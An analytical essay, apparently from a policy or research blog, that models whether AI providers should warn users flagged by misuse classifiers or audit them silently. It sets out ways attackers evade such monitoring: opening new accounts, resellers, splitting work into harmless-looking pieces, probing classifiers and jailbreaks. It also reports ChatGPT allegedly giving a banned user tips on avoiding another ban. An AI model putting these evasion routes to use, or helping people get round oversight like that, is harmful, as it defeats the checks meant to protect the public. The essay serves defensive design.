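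Earlier findings were mixed. Festic and colleagues cite Penney (2016), who found that traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. They also cite Marthews and Tucker (2017), who found a similar fall in sensitive Google searches. But Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught Austrian students about data collection and found no significant effect on their behaviour. People may be bothered less by knowing in general that companies collect data than by a badly timed reminder.

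The effect on innocent chatbot users has been argued more than measured. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the privacy practices of five chatbots and argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The risks of the observer effect from being watched by AI* makes a similar case from its author's research on social media, where some people who became aware of monitoring posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. Neither measures how many chatbot users would abandon a request after a warning.

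The hospital's 18.6% is the closest figure available, but the rate for AI users could be higher or lower. Hospital staff often need a record to treat a patient, which should make them less likely to back out after a warning than someone with an idle question. But they could also lose their jobs, which should make them more likely to back out. A provider could measure the rate fairly easily by showing a warning to a small random sample of flagged users, provided it did audit some of them.

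### Fewer false flags

Yan and colleagues conclude from Theorem 5 that organisations should refine their alerts so that fewer innocent events set them off, and should find ways to scare away fewer of the innocent users who still trigger one.

Reducing false flags means fewer innocent users are warned, and it could make warnings unnecessary. If the invented service cut its innocent flags by 85% and still flagged the same 90 attackers, it would have about 1,590 flags a day. Its 500 audits would cover 31% of them, enough to deter an attacker with the hospital payoffs without warnings.

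A provider that can make an improvement this large should do so before it considers warnings, but that won't always be possible. The easy gains in biology came from letting through everyday health and school questions. The innocent requests still being flagged are the professional work that looks most like misuse.

### Verified access for professionals

For that work, providers have begun to check who the user is. Anthropic runs one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and gives approved users models with looser safeguards in their field. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* gives similar access to selected institutions after reviewing their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Its models then answer questions on dual-use topics in more detail but still refuse to help with weapons, and they are closely monitored for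 abuse.

In the game, verification removes many of the flags most likely to be false alarms from the pool. Suppose half of the invented service's innocent flags come from professionals who get verified, and no attackers get verified. If each professional stands to lose a career worth $50,000, auditing 2% of their flags is enough to deter them from misuse, which takes about 100 audits a day and no warnings. The other 400 audits can then support warnings for 47% of the remaining flagged users, up from 30%. The provider stops about 42 attackers a day instead of 27, and the number of innocent users who quit falls from about 560 to 440.

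Vetted access spares legitimate users from warnings only if they can get it. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 for vetted users, only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still describes access for "vetted organizations", though security teams can now apply for a wider range of models. OpenAI requires a service agreement. A graduate student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a poorer country may do the same legitimate work but have no way to prove it, so more of the warnings would fall on such users.

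Anthropic also adjusts its Opus safeguards using "account trust signals", which it doesn't describe in detail. These signals could help users who can't join a programme, because a long record of ordinary use might count in their favour.

### Milder wording and appeals

The wording of a warning matters more to innocent users than to the attacker in the model, who cares only about his odds. A provider could say that most reviews find nothing wrong and that going ahead doesn't count against the user. If both statements are true, an innocent user has less reason to quit, while the attacker's chance of an audit and his penalty stay the same. Real attackers might also find a gentle message less frightening, but the model can't be used to estimate how much.

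Yan and colleagues suggest that a hospital could train its staff so that fewer of them quit legitimate requests after a warning. They calculated that, with a budget of 50 audits a day, cutting the quitting rate from 18.6% to about 1.9% would reduce the auditor's expected loss by 5% if each quit counted as a loss of 1, and by 13% if it counted as a loss of 5. The gains would probably be larger on an AI service that couldn't move its warnings to a rarer type of request.

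A mild notice can also put people off. Google tells Gemini users not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The notice contains no accusation, but honest users who follow it have to withhold information. Because everyone sees it, it probably does little to deter attackers either.

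Some innocent users will quit after a warning, however kindly it is worded, because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a warned user has a one-in-six chance of an audit, and audits wrongly ban 1% of innocent people. His chance of a wrongful ban is then one in 600. A consultant who would lose $6,000 of work has an expected loss of $10, so he should drop any request worth less than that to him. For someone with a throwaway account worth $20, the expected loss is about three cents. The warning therefore deters established professionals most, even though they are the users it is least needed for.

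Appeals can reduce this fear. If the provider quickly reversed nine in ten wrongful bans, the consultant's expected loss would fall to about $1. But users can currently appeal only after a ban, so a user who quits at the warning has nothing to appeal. The right to appeal would change his mind only if the warning mentioned it and he believed that someone reads the appeals.

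## When silent monitoring works better than a warning

Warnings can have a downside for the provider even if no innocent user quits. If a warning scares off an attacker, staff won't catch him misusing the model, and catching him might have been more valuable than deterring him. Whether to warn him or monitor him silently depends on how valuable catching him would be and how much he has to lose.

### Why staff audit only the warned requests

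In the 30% scheme, staff never audit a flagged request that went through without a warning. Yan and colleagues prove that this policy is best whenever the payoffs meet a certain condition (Theorem 4). Their result covers the type of alert the attacker chooses, which is the only type that gets warnings.

They prove it by comparing the slopes of lines on a graph, but moving a single audit gives the same answer. With the hospital payoffs, a warned user has to face a one-in-six chance of an audit, so each audit supports six warnings. If the auditor moves one audit to the requests without warnings, it also has to withdraw six warnings. Suppose all six of those requests come from attackers. The warnings would have made them quit, but now they go ahead. Staff catch one, which is worth R, and the other five each cause a harm of H.

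In general, each extra catch lets L/G attacks through without an audit, so moving the audit pays only if

R > H × L/G.

This reverses the earlier condition for warnings to help. With the hospital payoffs, the right side is 2,000 and R is only 100. Silent audits would make sense only if a catch were worth at least 11 to 22 times its estimated value, depending on which of the seven types of alert was involved.

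Yan and colleagues think payoffs like these are common, because an attacker usually has more to lose than to gain, and missing an attack usually hurts an organisation more than catching one helps it. Their full condition also includes the loss of usability, which favours silent monitoring.

The trade-off is the same for every audit, so in the model the provider either uses all its audits to back up warnings, or warns nobody and spreads the audits over all flagged requests.

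The audits behind warnings catch nobody, because warned attackers quit and staff never review requests from attackers who weren't warned. On the invented service, staff read 500 requests a day, all from innocent users, while 63 attackers a day get what they asked for. Even if the provider keeps paying for these audits and attackers don't try again, the results would misleadingly suggest that the service had no misuse.

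### Attackers with little to lose

If the only penalty is losing a cheap account, L falls from 2,000 to 40 and the deterrence threshold rises to 400/440, or 91%. The provider then has to audit ten of every eleven warned requests to make an attacker quit, so nearly everyone it deters would have been caught anyway. H × L/G is now 40, so silent audits are better when catching an attacker is worth more than 40.

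The table compares the two policies when the provider can audit 5% of flagged requests. G and H are both 400, and the figures exclude the loss of usability.

| Attacker's loss, L | Share warned | Result with warnings | Silent audits, R = 100 | Silent audits, R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.5% | −378 | −375 | −330 |
| 100 | 6.3% | −375 | −375 | −330 |
| 400 | 10% | −360 | −375 | −330 |
| 2,000 | 30% | −280 | −375 | −330 |

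When R is 100, the provider gains only 3 by silently monitoring the cheap-account attacker instead of warning him, so the choice hardly matters. Both results are close to −400, the provider's result with no audits. When R is 1,000, silent monitoring is better by 48, and it also works better than a warning against an attacker who stands to lose as much as he stands to gain.

If an attacker already has the answer he wanted and values it more than his account, a warning only lets him know that the classifier flagged his request.

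But answering before the audit can also make silent audits worse. Yan and colleagues assume that catching an attack leaves the auditor at least as well off as if nobody had attacked. If the model has already answered, however, the audit may come too late to prevent the harm, and R could be negative. If R were −300, silent audits would result in −395, and warnings would work better even against the cheap-account attacker. A provider that relies on silent audits therefore needs to achieve more than a late ban when it catches an attacker.

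### What a catch is worth to an AI provider

Silent monitoring can stop a plan before it does harm, but in the game, so can a warning that makes the attacker quit. Catching him is worth more than warning him only if he would have continued the plan by other means. For example, someone planning to break into a company's network might back out at the warning and find his tools elsewhere. If staff had instead read his requests in the first week of a month-long project, they could have banned him and, in a serious case, told the police.

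Let q be the chance that a warned attacker carries out the plan anyway, and suppose that catching an attacker ends the plan for good but brings no other benefit. With the hospital payoffs, one audit can support warnings to six attackers, whose total expected harm is then 6qH. If staff use the audit silently, they catch one of the six, and the other five do 5H of harm. Silence is therefore better if q is greater than five in six. By the same reasoning, the threshold for the cheap-account attacker is one in eleven.

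A catch can also lead staff to other accounts. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that operate across many requests. A reviewer who confirms misuse on one account could search those records for other accounts using the same unusual wording. Under the hospital payoffs, a catch would have to prevent about five further attacks to justify silence if preventing each one is worth 400. People who misuse cheap accounts are probably also the most likely to hold several, so catches may be worth most among these users, whom warnings deter least.

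However, a provider that keeps more of these records to make its audits useful may lose customers who have done nothing wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic can keep data for up to two years if it flags a violation, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model because of the retention rules.

The largest benefit of silent monitoring may be that it helps improve the classifiers. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Discovering a jailbreak can help developers block it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after one jailbreak prompted US export controls,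 Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Suppose a silent audit reveals a trick that 50 other attackers are about to use, and a new classifier stops 99% of them. At 400 per attack, that discovery is worth almost 20,000, ten times the value at which silent monitoring beats a warning under the hospital payoffs. The next audit to find the same trick adds almost nothing. A provider that values discoveries should therefore run a few audits silently to find new methods and give warnings before the rest, although the simple model always favours using only one of the two policies.

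### Reading the requests that users abandon

An AI provider can warn a user and still keep some of this information, because the user has already typed the request when the warning appears. The provider has the text whether or not he continues. At the hospital, an employee who quits after a warning never opens the record. Yan and colleagues say that quitting more or less reveals the attacker's identity but leaves no evidence for the auditor to act on.

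Staff could audit a sample of one in six warned requests, including those that users abandoned. On the invented service, they would read requests from four or five attackers a day. Audits without warnings would reach the same number, but the warnings would also turn away 27 attackers.

The provider would have to promise not to punish users for a request they abandoned, because an attacker who expects the same ban either way might as well continue. The provider would also have to avoid suggesting that quitting keeps a request private. Knowing that an abandoned request may still be reviewed might bother some innocent users, though no more than silent review would if they knew about it.

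Silent monitoring still has the advantage that an attacker who doesn't know staff are watching may go on to reveal the rest of his plan. If a warning makes him abandon his first request, that request alone may be too vague to act on. The provider has to weigh the extra evidence against the help its model gives him in the meantime.

### If one success could be catastrophic

The 30% scheme lets 63 attackers a day succeed on the invented service without anyone reading their requests. Silent auditing lets about 85 succeed that way, so warnings are an improvement. But if one successful attack in a million leads to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 2.3% with warnings and 3.1% with silent audits, and no provider should accept either risk.

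For harm on that scale, the provider has to refuse the request or answer it with a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes this approach. The company treats the underlying model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and relies on classifiers that block such requests in real time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the biology safeguards still bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology after the August update.

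Classifiers make mistakes, and one might put a dangerous request among those the provider is willing to serve. If staff read only the warned requests that users went ahead with, they could miss the mistake for a long time, because the attackers whose requests would have revealed it quit when they saw the warning.

The provider can guard against this by setting a minimum audit rate for flagged requests that get no warning. The table shows what this would cost for the invented service, with 90 flagged attackers a day and the hospital payoffs.

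| Audit rate without a warning | Share warned | Attackers who quit | Attackers caught | Unaudited successes | Provider's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 27 | 0 | 63 | −280 |
| 1% | 25.5% | 23 | 0.7 | 66.3 | −294 |
| 2% | 20.5% | 18.4 | 1.4 | 70.2 | −310 |
| 5% | 0% | 0 | 4.5 | 85.5 | −375 |

A 1% minimum audit rate uses about 75 of the 500 daily audits and makes the provider's result 5% worse, but staff catch about 20 attackers a month and can directly estimate how much misuse passes without a warning. The provider can also truthfully tell all its users that staff may review any flagged request, which it can't do if the rate is zero.

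That trade-off seems worthwhile for most services. The audits can reveal that the provider's classifier has misjudged a kind of request, so that the provider can start blocking it. They would not prevent a catastrophe that needs only one successful request, because 99% of the attackers who get no warning would still escape an audit. Staff could get more from the same 75 audits by concentrating on the subjects where a mistake would do the most damage.

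### What attackers learn from a visible safeguard

Warnings also give attackers information. Researchers who study physical security have long debated how much a defender should reveal. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) cites one model in which hiding a target's weakness can matter more than defending it, and other work in which showing the defences helps.

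Their own example is a ranger who protects two rhinos from a poacher. The rhinos graze in the lowlands on, say, 55% of days and in the hills on the rest. Each rhino is in a separate pasture, and the ranger can guard only one pasture. A poacher who knows the rhinos' habits does slightly better by attacking in the lowlands than by staying at home. The ranger can stop most attacks by sending the same message on every hill day and on 82% of lowland days. A poacher who gets the message thinks the rhinos are equally likely to be in either area, so he no longer expects to gain from an attack and stays at home. The ranger's average loss falls from 2.75 to 0.5.

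The message works by making the poacher less sure where the rhinos are. Rabinovich and colleagues warn that directly revealing which pasture the ranger is guarding would be counterproductive. An AI provider can similarly tell a user that staff may review his request without telling him which words triggered the classifier.

Even a vague notice helps an attacker if it appears every time a request is flagged. When he rewords a request and the fallback notice disappears, he knows he has got past the classifier. Anthropic tested Fable 5's hacking safeguards with an automated attacker that worked in much this way, restarting or rewinding over 400 turns whenever the safeguards blocked it. Developers who use the API also see which category triggered a refusal.

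Attackers learn much less from random warnings. Suppose the hypothetical service's classifier flags 90% of misuse, and the provider warns a random 30% of the attackers it flags. An attacker who sees no warning should still think there is an 86% chance that he was flagged. Attackers learn nothing from silent review until the provider acts on it.

### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

Anthropic cited the risk of probing to justify a hidden safeguard when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The safeguard targeted people who used the model to develop competing frontier models, for example by designing AI chips or building systems to train large models. According to the System Card, Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

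In the original wording, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic expected them to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

After two days of criticism, Anthropic was replacing the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding it. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff"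 and apologised.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the hidden measure as a switch to a less capable model. This contradicts the original wording, and according to the revised System Card, the measure modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running.

The best argument against secretly weakening answers was that a user who gets a weakened answer by mistake can't tell that anything is wrong. A user who is refused by mistake, mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, can see the refusal and find another way to do the work. Such mistakes seemed likely because the code for training a small model can look much like the code for training a frontier one.

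After Anthropic had made the switch between models visible, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. This suggests that a mistaken switch can do little harm, but it also shows how hard it would be for users to report one if it were silent.

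Other critics feared that academics would be unable to benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A benchmark score means little if the model's capabilities may be secretly limited. In Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the policy researcher Dean Ball says the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

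Howard's objection would apply to a visible restriction too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

The argument about false flags is much weaker against silent review, because a user whose request goes into an audit queue still gets the model's full answer. If the flag is wrong, he loses some privacy, but his work isn't affected. Trust is still something of a concern, since he can't tell whether anyone has read his conversation. A provider can reduce that concern by publishing its policy and audit rate without identifying the requests it flags.

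Anthropic's argument for narrower targeting could also apply to silent review. If attackers can't test a classifier, the provider may be able to catch the same misuse while flagging fewer innocent users. When Anthropic made its safeguard visible, it told users to expect more false positives for a while, which fits this reasoning.

With the hospital payoffs, though, the reduction in flags would have to be large. If a hidden classifier halved the invented service's flags and still caught the same 90 attackers, staff could audit about 10% of flagged requests. The provider's result would be about −350, worse than the −280 it gets from warnings with the broader classifier. Cutting flags by just over 70% would make warnings unnecessary, provided attackers knew the audit rate.

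## Attackers who retry, open new accounts or go elsewhere

In every calculation so far, an attacker who quits after a warning stays away. But under the 30% scheme, staff never audit a request that went through without a warning. An attacker who knows this could quit whenever a warning appears and keep coming back until he doesn't get one.

### Coming back under the same name

Yan and colleagues raise this objection and answer that quitting has already drawn attention to the employee. If he comes back later that day and opens the record, he gives the hospital the evidence it lacked, so they expect him to stay away for the rest of the day. If he returns on other days, the auditor can apply a rule for repeat requests and audit him as though he had been warned again, even if no warning appears.

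As they state it, the rule would not deter a returning attacker in the standard example. They say the auditor would audit a returning user with probability p₁ instead of p₀, but p₁ is the probability that a request gets both a warning and an audit, which is 5% in this example. An attacker who faces that chance of an audit still expects to gain 280. The rule deters him only if the auditor uses the probability that a warned request is audited, which is one in six.

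These extra audits come from the 1% or 5% of the budget that Yan and colleagues reserve for repeat requests. With 50 audits a day, 5% is two and a half audits, enough to audit one in six of 15 returning employees. In the test, reserving 5% instead of 1% reduced the hospital's gain from warnings fairly little. When each innocent quit counted as a loss of 1, the gain fell from 47.3% to 42.7% with 50 audits, and by about four points with 30 or 70. That drop reflects only having fewer audits for everything else. Nobody in the test quit and came back, so the test doesn't show whether the reserve is large enough.

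Yan and colleagues expect repeat requests to be rare. That may be true of attackers, but innocent employees who give up a request may still need the record. At the start of an average day, the policy with 50 audits would make about 24 innocent employees give up. If they all tried again, two and a half audits would cover only about 10% of them, too few to deter an attacker among them.

Still, the hospital can recognise an employee who returns, because he has only one login. An AI provider often can't.

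### Coming back under a new name

Suppose an attacker on the invented service can open accounts for free, and the provider can't tell that they belong to the same person. Each attempt has a 70% chance of going through without a warning, so he needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average. He has a 91% chance of succeeding within two attempts and 97% within three.

If every attacker does this, they all succeed and staff catch none of them. The provider's result is −400, compared with −375 without warnings, so warnings make it worse off even before counting the innocent users they scare away.

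Now suppose each new account costs the attacker c. After a warning, he can give up and get nothing, or pay c for another attempt worth 0.7 × 400 = 280. He gives up only if c is at least 280. At any lower price he keeps trying, and the provider's result stays at −400. In general, retries stop paying when

c ≥ G − a(G + L).

Auditing more flagged requests therefore lowers how much a new account must cost to deter an attacker. At an audit rate of 10%, an attempt is worth 160 to the attacker, so the account has to cost only 160.

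These figures still assume that an attacker would lose 2,000 if audited, which is unlikely if the provider doesn't know who he is. If he can lose only the account, L equals c, and the condition becomes c ≥ G(1 − a)/(1 + a). At an audit rate of 5%, a new account would have to cost about 90% of what the misuse is worth. Cheap accounts therefore weaken deterrence both by reducing the penalty and by making it less expensive to try again.

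Warnings can still help if some attackers can't switch accounts. If a share r of attackers can switch for free and the rest give up after a warning, the provider's result is −280 − 120r, which is better than −375 as long as r is below 79%. The loss from innocent users who quit would lower that limit.

### What a new account costs

AI providers make it slightly inconvenient to open a second account. Anthropic requires every new user to receive a code by text message and shows an error if another account has already used the phone number. A user banned for misuse can't reuse the same email address, according to Anthropic's *Creating a new account after deletion*. OpenAI lets users verify the first API key on up to three accounts with the same phone number.

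Phone verification for a new account is cheap to buy. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, it cost an average of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. These figures cover more than 500 online platforms, not AI services in particular. Paying a person to open an account costs more, about $12 to $15 according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026).

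In the standard example, an account has to cost 70% of what the misuse is worth (280/400). The table shows that these prices would discourage little misuse.

| Price of a new account | Retries stop paying if the misuse is worth less than |
|---|---|
| $0.26 (phone verification, US) | $0.37 |
| $4.93 (phone verification, Japan) | $7 |
| $15 (a hired person opens the account) | $21 |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big supplier's service worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90%. Even at a 21% success rate, the US price rises only to about $1.24 per successful verification.

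An attacker may not need his own account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial shadow market that resells access to leading models, and whose buyers include researchers in countries the providers don't serve. Okta, a company that sells login software, found resellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%. If the provider bans one of the reseller's accounts, the buyer loses little or nothing, and he may never see a warning sent to that account. But the reseller can read his requests and may secretly give him a weaker model.

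### Banned users who came back

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. They didn't find the credible and imminent planning that would have led the company to contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the same person killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (CP24, 2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy said the company learned that she had a second account only after her name became public (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, and the company promised to strengthen it.

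MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. A provider that wants to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts also has to stop its own model from helping them do so.

The case shows that a provider can lose track of someone whom staff have already reviewed and banned. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, because banned users who are kept out don't make the news.

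Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes attackers opening new accounts on a much larger scale. The company says that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. They got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic writes. Warning these accounts one at a time would achieve very little.

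### Raising the price of another attempt

Identity checks are the most direct way to keep banned users from opening new accounts. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a physical government ID, and sometimes a live selfie, in "a few use cases". If a provider compares IDs across accounts, a banned user needs someone else's ID to return, which should be much harder to get than a new phone number.

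ID checks would put off some honest users and exclude people without an acceptable ID. A provider could limit this by asking for ID only when a new account triggers a flag. Established users would then see the ordinary warning, and an attacker couldn't simply open another account to avoid it.

A provider can also try to recognise returning users by other means, such as shared payment methods. OpenAI says it takes steps to detect and stop new accounts after a ban. This doesn't have to work very often to deter someone with a lot to lose. Suppose the provider recognises a returning attacker with probability k, lets his request through without a warning, and always audits it. He loses 2,000 if it recognises him and otherwise expects to gain 280. Coming back stops paying when

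280(1 − k) ≤ 2,000k,

which means k has to be at least 12.3%, or about one in eight. But if the misuse is worth $1,000 and he can lose only a $20 account, the provider has to recognise him 98% of the time.

Some of these matches will be wrong, for instance when a family shares a payment card. A mistaken match leads to an audit and some loss of privacy, but the user still gets an answer. Automatically banning every matched account would do more harm.

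Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, which can discourage attackers who need many attempts. At five cents per blocked request, someone who had to test 10,000 wordings to get past a classifier would pay $500. The same charge wouldn't discourage an attacker in the 30% scheme, who has a 70% chance of success on each attempt. He would get an average of only 0.43 warnings before succeeding, and would pay about two cents.

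The provider could also change the lottery so that a new account doesn't bring a new draw. It could draw once a day for each kind of request and apply the result to everyone who makes that kind of request. A warned attacker would have to wait until the next day or ask for something substantially different. But attackers who share their results could learn which kinds of request are safe that day.

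### If another model will do

An attacker who gives up on one service may go to another. Suppose a different AI model would give him something worth w. He now leaves when his expected gain from staying falls to w instead of zero, so the deterrence threshold becomes

(G − w)/(G + L).

If w is 200, the threshold falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12. The same 5% audit rate can then support warnings on 60% of flagged requests, and 60% of attacks leave the service.

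This may only have moved the harm elsewhere, even though it looks like a success for the provider. The table assumes that the harm from an attack elsewhere equals the attack's value to the attacker, as is the case for an unaudited attack under the hospital payoffs.

| Value of the other model, w | Threshold | Attackers who leave | Harm on this service | Harm elsewhere | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
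| 0 | 16.7% | 30% | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| 100 | 12.5% | 40% | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| 200 | 8.3% | 60% | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| 280 | 5% | 100% | 0 | 280 | 280 |

As the alternative improves, less misuse appears in the provider's records. Total harm stays the same because the attacker still expects to gain 280 in every row, and harm equals gain in this example.

Warnings can be worse than silent audits if attacks elsewhere do enough harm. When w is 200 and 60% of attackers leave, the total result with warnings is better than the −375 from silent audits only if each attack elsewhere does less than about 358 of harm, compared with 400 on the original service. This assumes that attackers caught by silent audits don't continue elsewhere.

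If other providers also choose at random which flagged requests get a warning, attackers can retry by switching providers. If two equally good services each warn 30% of flagged requests, an attacker who moves to the second after a warning from the first succeeds 91% of the time. With three services, the figure is 97%. Okta says some resellers already connect to several providers so that customers can keep working when accounts are closed.

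Providers could prevent this by telling each other whom they have warned. Anthropic already shares technical indicators of distillation attacks with other AI developers, and says some of those developers had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Sharing warnings would be much harder to justify, because about 99% of the people warned on the invented service are innocent.

No agreement between providers covers open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run without having requests flagged or audited. The best of these models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones, so for work that closed models could already do a year ago, w may be close to G. If w were 380, the threshold would be 0.8%. Almost any audit rate would then make an attacker who knew about open-weight models switch to one, and nearly all the harm would still occur.

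Warnings can prevent more harm when only the newest closed models are good enough for what the attacker wants to do. This lasts until open-weight models catch up, and Anthropic argues that distillation helps other developers catch up faster. For now, running a large open model takes equipment and some skill, so w should be lower for an amateur than for a well-funded group.

### Work split into harmless-looking requests

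An attacker can also divide a harmful project into several requests. This doesn't help him if the classifier still flags them and reviewers still recognise them. At an audit rate of 5%, someone who needs four flagged requests has an 18.5% chance of at least one audit. That is above one in six, so he would stay away even without a warning.

Splitting helps the attacker when reviewers can't recognise the pieces. Let d be the chance that a reviewer who reads one piece realises it is part of something harmful. An audit then deters only d times as much, so the share of attacks the provider can stop with warnings falls from 30% to 30% × d. If d is below one in six, even auditing every warned request wouldn't make the attacker quit.

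Reading the account's history could help. Suppose reviewers recognise 10% of the pieces when they read only the flagged request, and 80% when they read everything the user has asked that month. The longer review takes five times as much work, so the audit rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the provider can now deter 4.8% of attacks with warnings, where it could deter none before.

One account's history isn't enough to detect misuse if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts. In the distillation campaigns, Anthropic saw prompts similar to one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless. The purpose became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider has to look for that pattern across accounts, and once it finds one, it has little reason to send a warning instead of closing all the accounts involved.

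If flags become rarer after a provider introduces warnings, attackers may just have learned to avoid the classifier. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, prove something similar about software that detects AI-written text. In their model, writers choose how much to use AI and how much to edit the result, and pay a penalty if the software flags it. Detection never makes the feature that the software looks for more common, but under some conditions it leads certain writers to use AI more, because they can edit that feature out. The model has no audits or warnings, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that a provider should judge warnings by what audits find as well as by the number of flags.

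### Automated attackers

When a program sends harmful requests, a warning can deter only the person who runs it. The warning's effect depends on how that person has set the program to respond.

If the program always proceeds after a warning, warnings neither help nor harm the provider, whose result is again −375. The program gets a warning on 30% of its requests and an audit on one in six of those, so 5% of its requests are audited, the same as without warnings. If the program quits after a warning and tries again from another account, the provider's result falls to −400. Automation makes retrying easier because the program can start the next attempt in seconds.

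The provider could require a person to confirm a flagged request before it goes ahead. This would slow down an attacker's program, but it would also hold up honest customers' unattended agents.

### Many attackers and one audit budget

Each additional attacker also makes audits less likely for all the others, because one budget covers all audits. Das and colleagues model fraud by people who lie about themselves to get a larger payment. They prove that if the audit budget is too small for the number of people, everyone claiming the largest payment is an equilibrium under any audit policy, meaning that nobody gains by being the only honest one. The budget needed to rule this out grows in proportion to the number of people.

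For example, suppose 10,000 people can claim either $500 or $1,000, and the penalty for a false claim is $5,000. Only 500 of them qualify for the larger payment, and the agency can audit 200 claims. If everyone else is honest, the agency can audit 40% of the larger claims, so a person who lies loses money on average. If everyone claims $1,000, it can audit only 2% of them, and a person who lies gains an extra $500 for an expected penalty of $100. To make lying unprofitable even then, the agency needs more than 1,000 audits.

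The danger is smaller, but still present, if most of an AI provider's flags come from innocent users, who have no reason to start attacking. Suppose the invented service hires enough staff for 1,700 audits a day. With 9,999 innocent flags, these audits deter attackers as long as they send no more than 201 flagged requests in total. Above that, the audit rate drops below one in six and attacking becomes worthwhile for all of them. A group of attackers could also use up audits by sending many harmless requests designed to trigger flags.

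Das and colleagues don't include warnings in their model, but one way for a service that uses them to cope with a surge in flags is to warn a smaller share of flagged users. If the invented service's flags double to about 20,000 and it still has 500 audits, it can keep each warned user's chance of an audit at one in six by halving the share it warns to 15%. If it keeps warning 30%, the chance falls to one in 12, and attackers with no better option elsewhere will ignore the warnings.

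## Whether attackers will believe the warning

A one-in-six chance of an audit deters an attacker only if he believes in it. The provider has to keep auditing after it stops seeing misuse, and attackers have to estimate the odds about right. But staff might audit one in six warned requests while most attackers assume that nobody reads them, or the provider might stop auditing and rely for a while on its reputation for auditing.

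Under the 30% scheme, the chance that a warned request is reviewed is just high enough to make attackers quit, so an attacker who underestimates it will continue. If the provider warns only 15% of flagged requests, the chance rises to one in three, and an attacker who believes it is half that will still quit. But the provider then deters at most 15% of attacks.

### Audits that find nobody

The audits find no misuse as long as the scheme works, so a manager may be tempted to cut them. On the hypothetical service, 27 warned attackers quit each day and about 2,440 warned innocent users click "proceed".

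If the manager stops the audits and attackers find out, all 27 go ahead, but only about one in 91 of the warned requests that proceed is misuse. With the hospital payoffs, catching an attacker is worth 500 to the provider (a benefit of 100 instead of a harm of 400), so the average audit is worth about 5.5. A manager who judges audits by what they find would restart them only if each cost less than that, or about 1.4% of the harm from a missed attack. Audits may well cost less than this share of the harm for serious cybercrime, but that is less likely for spam.

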